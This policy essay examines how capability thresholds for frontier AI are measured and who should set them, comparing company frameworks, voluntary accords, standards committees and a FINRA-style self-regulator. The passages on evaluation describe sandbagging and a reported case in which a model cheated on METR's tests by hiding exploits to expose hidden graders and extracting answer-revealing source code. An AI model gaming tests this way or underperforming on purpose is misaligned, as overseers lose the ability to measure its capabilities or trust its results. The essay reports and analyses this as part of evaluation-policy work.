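A rule can fix the elicitation effort in advance or leave it to judgment. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, specified 1 percent of compute. In October 2024, the company replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the efforts it expects from adversaries because, according to the policy's changelog, specific methods can go out of date. That is true, but outsiders can check whether a company used 1 percent of compute more easily than whether it matched an imagined adversary. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations lacked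 basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. A workable compromise is to require a fixed minimum of effort, plus any newer technique known to raise scores.

Some models score below their actual ability on tests. A model trained to refuse hacking requests may fail tasks it is able to complete, so testers need a version without that training. A model might also underperform when it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. If testers cannot overcome this, OpenAI's framework suggests using a conservative upper bound instead of the measured score.

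### What counts as success

Testers can run the same model on the same tasks with the same harness and get very different results depending on how they score the runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a "50 percent time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

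METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result then depended on what METR did with those attempts:

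| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If the threshold were 50 hours, the model would be below it under the first rule and above it under the other two. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

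METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure could be backwards for a test of hacking, because a model that breaks into the grading system to read the answers has carried out a hack. A cyber protocol should at least record such attempts separately and count them as evidence of capability. It should also specify the exact wording of the instructions, since METR believes that prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

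### The cut-off and the margin

Suppose the body decides that a model crosses the threshold if it solves at least 20 of 40 hacking tasks. A developer's model has a true success rate of 55 percent, so it should cross, and on average it will solve 22. But any single run involves luck. If each task is an independent trial with a 55 percent chance of success, the chance of solving 19 or fewer is

P(X ≤ 19) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(40−k), summed from k = 0 to 19, or about 21 percent.

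The model therefore scores below the threshold in about one run in five. If the developer makes three independent runs, the chance that at least one scores below the threshold is 1 − 0.787^3, or about 51 percent. With ten runs, it is 91 percent. A developer that is allowed to choose which run to report can usually get a dangerous model past this test without altering any results.

The rule for combining runs can reverse this. If the body counts the model as crossing the threshold when *any* of three runs reaches 20, it misses the model only about 1 percent of the time. If it pools all three runs and applies the same 50 percent cut-off, it misses the model about 12 percent of the time. Either rule works only if the body knows about every run. More tasks also help. With 400 tasks and a cut-off of 200, the chance of a miss in a single run falls to about 2 percent. These figures depend somewhat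 on assuming that all tasks are equally hard. If the model had a 90 percent chance on half of the original 40 tasks and 20 percent on the other half, it would score below the cut-off in about 13 percent of runs, and at least once in three runs about a third of the time.

Another remedy is to add a safety margin by lowering the trigger, for example from 20 tasks to 16. The model with a true rate of 55 percent would then escape the trigger only 2 percent of the time, but a weaker model with a true rate of 35 percent would trip it in about 31 percent of runs, up from about 4 percent. The right trigger can't be chosen from these statistics alone, because it depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with an unnecessary burden.

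The margin must also allow for progress between tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. A body testing quarterly with a 50 percent cut-off would have seen one score well below the cut-off and the next well above it, with no warning in between.

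Companies have found it hard to quantify this margin. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The company dropped it in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise buffer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses a lower alert threshold, meant to flag a model before it can reach the critical level between rounds of tests.

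By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High cyber level, Axios reported. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that level on 1 September, after the company had gathered more evidence. Presuming that a model may have reached a level suits a noisy test, because an ambiguous result brings the safeguards into force while testing continues. As models improve, though, the presumption will cover nearly all of them, and the threshold will no longer distinguish between them.

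### Who runs the test

Developers have the best access to their own models and the most to gain from a favorable result. An outside tester has less to gain but also less access, and its independence depends on the contract. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR reports an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But it also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

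Experts prefer accredited outside testers. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 people from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, respondents agreed most strongly that external actors should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They favored accredited third parties to check whether a model has crossed one (1.28), ahead of government bodies (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79).

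### Retiring a test

A test is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI reported 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra then scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and nearly the maximum with the other harness. ARC Prize is already working on what its next benchmarks should measure.

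A saturated hacking test can still show that a model has passed a 50 percent cut-off, but not by how much, so it cannot be used to test for a higher level such as OpenAI's Critical. The body then needs harder tasks, and replacing the test can move the threshold even if the cut-off stays the same. Suppose a model that solves 50 percent of the old tasks solves 30 percent of the new ones. If the body keeps the cut-off at 50 percent, it has raised the threshold and exempted models that the old test covered.

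To avoid this, the body can run both tests on the same group of models and set the new cut-off so that the same models cross it as crossed the old one. This works only while the models' scores on the old test still differ, so the replacement should be ready well before they all reach 99 percent, perhaps when the best model reaches 80 percent.

Given the capture-the-flag figures above, even the quarterly updates in Hassabis's plan would have been barely fast enough. But testing that often can make evaluations less thorough. Anthropic's first policy required a full assessment every three months, which the company says led teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. In 2024 it switched to an assessment after six months of accumulated improvements, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute if that came sooner. A body could run a quick automated test on every new model and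 keep the thorough assessment for those that come near the cut-off.

### How companies set their thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's publications show how much the companies' methods have in common. Its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares compute thresholds, capability thresholds and outcome-based thresholds, which are set by identifying an intolerable result and considering whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario leading to it. Capability thresholds are the most common, and the brief favors them over compute thresholds. The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) adds that members' frameworks typically cover a few severe and irreversible risks, with thresholds at which a company may pause deployment or further development until it has sufficient safeguards. Even in biology, where companies have worked on thresholds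 for years, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes setting and evaluating them as challenging.

**Anthropic** has changed the consequences of its thresholds the most. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its next safety level to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risks. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. Earlier versions implied that it would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped this and turned some of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now commits to delaying its models for safety only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when its competitors also have strong safeguards.

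Anthropic's stated reason for the change is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, report a second reason in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Crossing a threshold could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. They worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also object that Anthropic still largely grades its own work. On balance they came to accept the new version because it is more honest than a promise the company would not have kept, leaves existing safeguards in place and requires regular public reports on risk.

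The incentive that Williams and Freund describe is a problem whenever a company does its own measuring for a threshold with serious consequences. Anthropic removed the consequences, but a standard-setting body could keep them and have someone other than the company do the measuring.

Version 3.0 also raised the threshold for automated AI research. The lower of two earlier thresholds applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had announced that its latest model did not reach this threshold, but that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule this out. The new policy kept only the higher threshold, which applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The change removed the lower threshold as the company's models were approaching it, though the timing does not prove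 a motive.

Anthropic revised the wording in April to make clear that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity, and revised it again in July. A model would not now cross this part of the threshold if AI greatly sped up research but other factors kept the overall rate of progress constant. In the policy's example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would mean growth of about 81-fold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The policy has no threshold for hacking. Earlier versions listed cyber operations, but only as something under assessment, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal.

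OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, partly because it was releasing models more often and needed tests it could run at that pace. It split its old model autonomy category, keeping formal thresholds for self-improvement but making long-range autonomy and self-replication research topics without thresholds, because it considered its account of how they could cause harm too immature. If a model reached the Critical level, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

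OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, a hold on the largest planned training run, and stricter isolation and monitoring. Many Astra workloads stopped, but some training and evaluation continued under the new controls. OpenAI disrupted its own work, which is evidence that a voluntary threshold can change what a company does. But the company also measured the capability, wrote the new safeguards and decided when they were good enough for work to resume. According to the post, OpenAI needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

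In late November OpenAI proposed that developers share a set of capability thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends basing them on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. If a model assigns probability P to a passage of N tokens, its perplexity is P^(−1/N). Perplexity also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Two models might both give a passage a probability of 10^−100, but if one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their perplexities are 10 and about 18. Developers can correct for this by calculating perplexity per character, but they would also have to agree on the test text and keep it out of training data.

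InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories are difficult to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity also measures general ability, so like training compute it can rank models without showing whether one can hack a power grid.

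**Google DeepMind** calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation, a model's power to change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and cited its own research on how AI systems manipulate people. Schuett and colleagues list its 2025 framework, along with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, as committing the company to pause when a model crosses a threshold and the company lacks adequate safeguards, though Anthropic has since dropped its commitment.

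### Who experts think should set thresholds

The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in autumn 2024 firmly opposed leaving thresholds to companies alone. That option scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements, while leaving them to governments alone scored −0.42. Respondents preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold (1.44).

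Private-sector respondents were less worried than others about the limits of current evaluations, with average scores of 0.67 against 1.46. They were also less keen for companies to notify an independent public body after crossing a capability threshold, at 0.50 against 1.33. Only about a fifth of the respondents who named a sector worked in business, so these differences are based on few people. The survey also drew heavily on experts who already advise the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, and included no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea. Respondents gave an average score of −0.03 to an arrangement close to what the industry now proposes, in which governments set outer bounds and companies choose their own thresholds within them.

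## Whether to let industry experts write the rule

Most of the people who know how to count training compute, or how to get the best performance out of a model, work for the companies that a threshold would bind. A private standards body would let some of them write the rule. Supporters also expect such a body to revise thresholds faster than an agency, pay engineers what they could earn elsewhere, draw its budget from the industry and win better compliance. Some of these claims are strong, but a few are better reasons to consult industry experts than to let them decide.

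### The case for delegation

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) argues that insider knowledge lets the industry write better rules than an agency could. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this argument, since OpenAI knew of two settings that roughly tripled its model's score and that the official testers were not using. The government has also struggled to keep experts. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates frontier models, resigned after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

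A company may keep what it knows about testing to itself when a high score would bring safety duties. An agency could require companies to disclose their test methods and still write the rule itself. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* says that companies have only part of the necessary knowledge. Engineers understand how systems fail and how to test them, while lawyers understand who is responsible for harm and what process people are owed, and few people know both fields well.

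Thomas also expects a private body to work faster, which matters for a threshold that may need review every year. Agencies can be very slow. Just Security cites the 1978 federal guidelines on whether hiring tests discriminate, which agencies wrote for paper-and-pencil aptitude tests and have never updated for machine learning. Recent Supreme Court decisions have also made it easier for companies to challenge new agency rules, according to *Governing AI Without Agencies*.

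Bodies outside government can be slow too. The European standards bodies responsible for the AI Act's technical standards on high-risk systems missed their August 2025 deadline, and the Commission proposed postponing parts of the law as a result. By contrast, the Commission raised its guidance figure for general-purpose models tenfold within a few months. Whether the people writing the rule want it soon seems to matter more than whether they work in government. Thomas admits that an SRO under no pressure would do best to write one set of rules that satisfies its statute and then stop. Companies near a threshold would usually have reason to hurry when it should rise and to delay when it should fall.

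The argument about pay is stronger. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, far more than Congress lets civil servants earn. At that rate, a team of 36, the size of the EU's evaluation unit, would cost $36 million a year, well under the $100 million that California's vetoed bill set as the minimum cost of a covered training run. An agency's main obstacle is therefore the limit on individual salaries.

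Under Hassabis's plan, the leading developers would pay for the body. Membership fees are more stable than funding from a legislature, as a University of Oxford (2016) law blog post notes about finance. But they make a regulator depend on the companies it regulates. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly criticized FINRA for favoring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. To dilute any one developer's influence, Thomas would charge the companies that supply computing power and have the statute set a minimum and maximum fee. He expects these companies to pass the cost on to their customers, so the industry would not bear all of it.

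Thomas accepts that Congress could give a public agency most of these advantages by statute, letting it hire outside the normal federal pay scale, charge the industry, skip the usual timetable for public comment and put industry experts on its committees. But he argues that Congress has never given a direct regulator these features, while it has repeatedly created SROs that have them.

That is too sweeping if the features are taken separately. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges the national banks it supervises for its costs and sets its own pay scale. The Food and Drug Administration has collected fees from drug makers since 1992. Neither pays its engineers anything like $1 million, though, and Thomas is probably right that Congress would not allow it. But a binding SRO would also need a new statute, so both options depend on Congress. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying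 Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for Congress to create a new expert agency instead, which Thomas considers the hardest option to get passed.

Finally, companies may be more willing to follow rules they helped to write. According to the University of Oxford post, one reason for an industry to police itself is that a few members' misconduct can bring tighter regulation on all of them. Thomas adds that developers want to see their rivals scrutinized. But a company can still drop a rule it wrote, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, arguing that less careful competitors would carry on.

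A joint rule could solve that problem if it bound everyone. City Journal, which favors self-regulation, says the biggest hurdle to it is getting these rivals to collaborate. Every major developer except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, according to Lawfare, but the Forum has no statutory authority and nobody has to join. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, as Hassabis's plan does, but wanted a clear and precise path to mandatory ones. Reliable compliance would therefore still require government enforcement.

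### What expertise cannot settle

Even perfect technical knowledge would not determine where a threshold belongs. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026; Clark works at Anthropic) describes two limits on current AI governance. The "technical limitation" is that legislatures, agencies and courts find it very hard to control AI systems with their usual tools, which is why almost all governments have turned to outside standards organizations. This leads to the "democratic limitation", which is that many of the choices these organizations make are about values, but the people making them do not answer to the public.

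OpenAI's framework covers disasters with thousands of casualties, while the state laws start at just over 50. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to contribute to either kind of disaster, but they have no special authority on which number the law should use, or on how much risk other people should accept in return for better medicine or cheaper software.

Such judgments can enter technical documents unnoticed. Just Security describes a hypothetical government agency that uses AI to look for fraud, with no public standard for how many innocent people it may flag. The agency or its supplier must choose an error rate, and if the system causes harm, courts use the internal documents to help decide what the law required. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. A published limit on errors might have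 forced an earlier correction, but none existed.

Supporters of a private body can fairly reply that the state laws already let each large developer set its own capability thresholds. A joint body with outside members would be more accountable than a developer acting alone. It would still be less accountable than a legislature, so the democratic objection is stronger where a private body would replace public rules than where it would replace each company's own rules.

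### Conflicts of interest and displaced laws

An engineer on loan from a developer may own shares in it and will probably go back to work there. They can bias a threshold in the developer's favor without being dishonest. Under Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress, for example, a compute threshold meant to cover the same capability two years later could fall anywhere in an almost ninefold range. An expert could defend either end, but the higher figure exempts many more models. Just Security notes that industry participants in standards groups have an incentive to keep specifications loose.

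*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, an earlier proposal for an AI SRO, replies that every regulatory scheme faces capture. It argues that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that an SRO would replace this with a formal, public process. That would be an improvement, but companies could take part in the public process and keep lobbying.

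A private rule may also replace a public one. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article called *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts SROs only as one part of AI regulation. He warns against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed and rests on nearly a century of federal securities law. AI has no comparable body of law. If Congress created the private body first, legislators might feel that they had dealt with the problem and never pass such laws.

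A federal statute could also override state laws. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warned of an industry-written federal standard that would do so. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. After the draft leaked and drew criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it. But Congress could create a private standards body and leave state laws in place, so this objection applies to particular bills more than to delegation itself.

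In finance, authority eventually moved back toward the government. According to the Cato Institute, gaps in self-regulation led Congress to expand the SEC's powers in 1975. This is somewhat reassuring, though the change came decades after Congress first authorized self-regulation.

Private oversight can also weaken other private checks. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) presents an economic model in which a self-regulatory organization's investigations can displace the reputational penalties that clients would otherwise impose on a firm, leaving the clients worse off. By analogy, a bank that buys AI services might ask fewer questions about a model's safety once an industry body has approved it.

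### The second-best defense

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend private standards while conceding that they are not binding, that their development may be undemocratic and that industry can capture it. But they warn against the "nirvana fallacy", the economist Harold Demsetz's name for rejecting a real arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. Public regulation also has faults, and the features people want from it conflict. For instance, democratic procedures slow it down, and detailed rules go out of date sooner. Mueller and Yoo think that careful design and government support can make capture manageable, and that private standards then do better than traditional regulation.

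It is right to compare private bodies with real agencies, but the evidence offered is less convincing for thresholds because it comes from fields such as the internet, mobile networks and encryption. Companies in those fields often adopt standards because their products have to work together. A phone maker that ignores the mobile network standard ends up with phones that cannot make calls, but a developer that ignores a safety threshold saves money.

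Mueller and Yoo also count on competition between voluntary standards to reveal the best practices. If companies capture one standard, a better one can replace it. A threshold with legal force has no competitor, so capturing it does more damage.

### When a self-regulator is lax

In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) model how much enforcement a self-regulatory organization (SRO) would choose if it cared only about its members. A broker invests a client's money, and because the client cannot see how the investment turned out, the broker can report a poor result and keep the difference. Clients can rely on a penalty for brokers whom an investigation catches lying, or they can offer a success fee large enough to make honest reporting worthwhile. When investigations are rarer, the penalty deters less and the fee has to be larger. The SRO therefore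 investigates less often than clients would like, because its members earn higher fees even when they report honestly.

*Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) gives a numerical example of this. An investment returns 200 a quarter of the time and 20 otherwise. An investigation costs the SRO 10 and the government 40, because the government has less access to information. The table gives the paper's payoffs, in the model's own units, and the success fees that its assumptions imply. The percentages are the share of poor results each body investigates.

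| Situation | SRO investigates | Government adds | Success fee | Brokers' payoff | Clients' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat from government | 32% | 0% | 83 | 17 | 7 |
| Threat, SRO does nothing | 0% | 67% | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Threat, SRO stays at 32% | 32% | 32% | 23 | 10 | 9 |
| Threat, SRO raises its rate | 67% | 0% | 20 | 11 | 13 |

Left alone, the SRO investigates 32 percent of poor results. If it investigated none, the fee would rise to 180 and too few clients would hire a broker. If the government can also investigate, staying at 32 percent earns the brokers only 10, because the government adds costly investigations of its own. The brokers' best choice is then 67 percent, the rate the government would choose if it were the only investigator. At that rate the government has no reason to add investigations and does none, and the clients' payoff rises from 7 to 13.

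The SRO does only enough to keep the government from stepping in, so its standard depends on what the government could do. When Van Koten and Ortmann raise the cost of a government investigation from 40 to 55, the government's preferred investigation rate falls to 54 percent, and the SRO's falls with it. Clients' payoff drops to 11, and brokers' rises to 14. If the same holds for AI, developers would gain from a weak government supervisor and have a reason to lobby against funding it.

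The government also has to see what the SRO does before it responds. If both choose at the same time, the payoffs in the original example lead to the second row of the table, where the SRO leaves all the work to the government and clients do slightly worse than under a lax SRO with no government threat. *Self-regulation and meta-regulation* describes a "bad" outcome of this kind and finds that the government can prevent it by supervising the SRO itself. The supervision may be fairly light, such as checking that the SRO carries out the policies it has announced.

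Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 people in Prague play versions of the game in which the SRO moves first. In the last few rounds, 50 to 60 percent of pairs made the choices the theory predicts, compared with the 11 percent expected by chance. The players in the government's role nearly always responded sensibly, while those in the SRO's role were slower to foresee that response. This is modest support for the model, but the players could see all the payoffs, and a real government rarely knows its own so precisely.

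### Whether AI fits the model

The model is about how often to investigate, so it applies to where a threshold is set only by analogy. It also assumes that the SRO serves its members as a group. A board with an independent majority might not do that, and developers of different sizes may want different thresholds.

A larger difference is that the people at risk in the model are paying clients, and the SRO has to keep enough of them to stay profitable. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have dealt with the developer, so they cannot restrain it by taking their business elsewhere. An AI standards body could therefore be even more lax than the model predicts. Investigations in the model also reveal the truth, whereas a safety test can miss a dangerous AI system.

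The hardest condition to meet is a credible threat from the government. Thomas also relies on such a threat, since he would let the supervisor demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the SRO's response is inadequate. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June showed that the government can seriously hurt a developer. But the government lifted the restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations, and companies learned little about what standard would have prevented them.

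This is a problem for the argument from expertise. If the government lacks the experts to write a threshold, it will also struggle to replace the SRO's version when that is too weak, and the companies will know this. The court decisions that make agency rules easier to challenge weaken the threat of replacement further. The government may need fewer experts if it delegates, but it still needs enough to write its own rule.

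### Which parts can be delegated

A question is technical if better measurements would settle disagreements about it, and experts can answer it. If two people who agree on all the facts would still answer differently because they differ in how much they fear a disaster or value rapid innovation, the question involves a value judgment and a public body should decide it. Most steps in setting a threshold involve both kinds of question.

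| Step | Question for experts | Question for a public body |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the harm | How could a model contribute to it? | How many deaths or how much damage should count? |
| Updating a compute threshold | How quickly is training becoming more efficient? | Should the threshold follow a fixed capability or the leading companies? |
| Designing a test | Which tasks and techniques reveal the capability? | How skilled and persistent an attacker should the test assume? |
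| Choosing a cut-off | How often does each option miss dangerous models or flag harmless ones? | How much worse is a miss than a false alarm? |
| Attaching duties | What would each duty cost and prevent? | Should crossing the threshold bring scrutiny or block release? |

The cut-off shows how the two can work together. In the 40-task hacking test from the previous section, lowering the cut-off from 20 to 16 reduced misses of the dangerous model from 21 to 2 percent but raised false alarms about the weaker one from 4 to 31 percent. Suppose that both kinds of model are equally common and that a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm. The lower cut-off is then better if

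0.21k + 0.04 > 0.02k + 0.31,

which means that k must be above about 1.4. If only one model in ten is dangerous, k must be above about 13. Experts can estimate the error rates and how common dangerous models are. A public body should choose k, preferably before anyone knows which companies' models would be covered as a result.

By this test, Hassabis's proposal would give the private body too much power, because it lets the body decide which models count as frontier. Thomas favors an SRO but would have the supervisor update the threshold and the SRO only advise. He reasons that the threshold determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, so incumbents would want to set it to their own advantage. Hadfield and Clark also divide the work, with governments setting the required outcomes and licensed private regulators finding ways to achieve them.

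The division would not prevent every abuse. Technical staff could omit an inconvenient cut-off from the list of options, or estimate the error rates from tasks that make their former employers' models look safe. The supervisor would have to rerun some of the tests to notice.

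## Choosing the kind of private body

People who call for "a FINRA for AI" have quite different bodies in mind, and the differences determine who could move a threshold. To compare them, suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Early in 2027, evaluators find that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 can run hacking operations that only models above the threshold could run a year earlier. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency would produce about that change. Someone proposes lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^25, and two developers with models between the two figures object. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how existing bodies work.

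| Form | Who drafts the change | Who votes | Who approves | Likely time | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Signatories | Each signatory, for itself | Nobody else | Days, or never | Bad publicity |
| Consensus committee | Experts from national standards bodies | National standards bodies | The standards organization | 18 months to 3 years | Nothing, unless a law or contract cites the standard |
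| Supervised SRO | SRO staff and industry committees | SRO board, sometimes after an industry ballot | Government supervisor | Several months to several years | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Competing licensed regulators | Each regulator | No joint vote | Government licenses the regulator, not each rule | Weeks to months | Loss of certification |
| Public rule, private evaluators | Agency or legislature | Legislators or agency heads | The same officials | About a year, often longer | Government penalties |

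### Voluntary accords

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits each company to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's own board receives the reports.

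The signatories also agreed to meet and set standards and best practices, which could include a common threshold. So far each company uses its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. An auditor can check whether a company's controls operate as intended, but a company can still get a clean report if it intended those controls to start only at a very high level of capability.

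In the test case, the six companies could lower the threshold at their next meeting, which is faster than any other form allows. But the two that object could keep using the old figure.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. Each of the six companies has its own committee, and none of the committees oversees the industry. A Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, coordinates federal efforts, according to the Czech news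 site iDNES.cz (2026).

Companies can also choose among accords. In November, six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits them to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced. On 4 December, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles with executives from several leading developers present. The principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

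### Consensus standards committees

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards on subjects ranging from screw threads to management systems. Its members are national standards bodies, which nominate experts to draft a text. Many of the experts work for companies in the field. Each participating country then has one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. ISO offers its committees schedules of 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard.

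At that pace, the change in the test case would arrive between mid-2028 and the start of 2030, when the models that prompted it would be long obsolete. ISO also aims for consensus, meaning that no important interest maintains its opposition on a substantive point. Consensus works well for setting the width of a shipping container, because everyone gains from agreeing on one. But any agreed capability threshold leaves some companies worse off, and a consensus rule lets them delay agreement for as long as they are willing to argue.

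CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organizations writing the AI Act's technical standards, work in a similar way but give larger countries more votes. If the European Commission requests a standard and then cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A company may also prove compliance some other way. The 10^25 threshold is outside this system because legislators wrote it into the Act.

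A committee of this kind could still help whoever sets a threshold. It could standardize how developers count synthetic data, for instance, or what a tester must record about a harness. Counting rules need revision, but they don't go out of date as fast as the threshold itself.

### How FINRA changes a rule

FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it. FINRA's staff draft a rule, committees that include member firms comment on it, and the board votes. FINRA then files the rule with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes it for public comment.

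The SEC has 45 days from publication, or 90 if it extends the period, to approve a proposed FINRA rule, reject it or open formal proceedings. If it opens proceedings, the limit rises to 240 days. If the SEC misses the final deadline, the rule counts as approved. But rules on fees or on FINRA's own administration take effect on filing, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

An AI statute that copied these provisions would need two changes. First, it should remove approval by default, which is dangerous when the supervisor is short of experts. A change that exempts half the industry could take effect while the only people able to check it were busy. Second, it should bar the SRO from filing a threshold change as an administrative matter, because a change described as "adjusting for hardware progress" can sound administrative.

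When a firm breaks a rule, a FINRA panel hears the case and can fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute points out that expulsion can effectively bar a firm from the industry.

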